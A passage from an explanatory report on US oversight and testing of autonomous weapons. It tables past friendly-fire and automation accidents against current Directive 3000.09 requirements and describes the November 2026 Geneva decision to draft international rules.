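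The first official assessment of the cuts, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found in June that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office has stopped overseeing operational tests of some weapons, including a new Army assault aircraft, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. The Senate bill would give the office a central role in testing autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association reported.

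### Past recommendations and present rules

The table compares the main recommendation or remedy after each accident with current requirements. The third column refers to Directive 3000.09 unless it names another source.

| Accident | Recommendation or remedy | Current requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Show whether a contact is climbing or descending; train crews under stress | Displays that trained operators readily understand; realistic tests | No measured standard for crews under stress |
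| Dhahran, 1991 | Correct the clock error | Retesting after changes; monitoring for new operating conditions | No deadline for warning crews of a known fault |
| Tornado, 2003 | Narrower missile criteria; better IFF procedures | A design that accounts for risks to aircraft and people who are not targets | Officials check this in the senior review, which base defence can skip |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Explicit consent before firing; crews who question the software | Displays that show what the system will do; certified training | No required rate for catching false tracks |
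| McCain, 2017 | Safer steering mode; clearer controls and procedures | Navy instructions on transferring control; physical throttles | The directive excludes ship controls |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | More joint practice; reliable IFF | Clear information on the system's status | Buying rules cannot supply joint practice |

The Gettysburg case shows that a written rule may achieve little. In December 2024 the directive already required clear information about a system's status, yet the watch on the cruiser did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning.

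Units also lack a reliable way to pass warnings to each other. A warning about false tracks, for example, never reached the Patriot crews in Kuwait. The Senate bill would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record would help only if crews reported faults, which the Gettysburg's crew did not, and if someone passed the reports on quickly.

The bill also proposes a command for robotic and autonomous systems that would be responsible for joint training, one of the weaknesses the Gettysburg group identified. Hegseth is already setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo calls for it to be operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

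### The Geneva decision

American policy binds only American forces, though allied aircraft and airliners fly in the same airspace as their weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat reported the decision that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

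Governments did not decide whether rules on autonomous weapons would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Just Security reports that the UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions.

Even close allies describe human control differently. Britain's defence ministry refers to "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The drafters will also have to decide how to treat defensive systems like Patriot. Requiring a person to approve every shot would prohibit the automatic mode that may be needed against a large missile salvo, but an exemption as broad as the American one would cover the kind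 of system that shot down White's jet.
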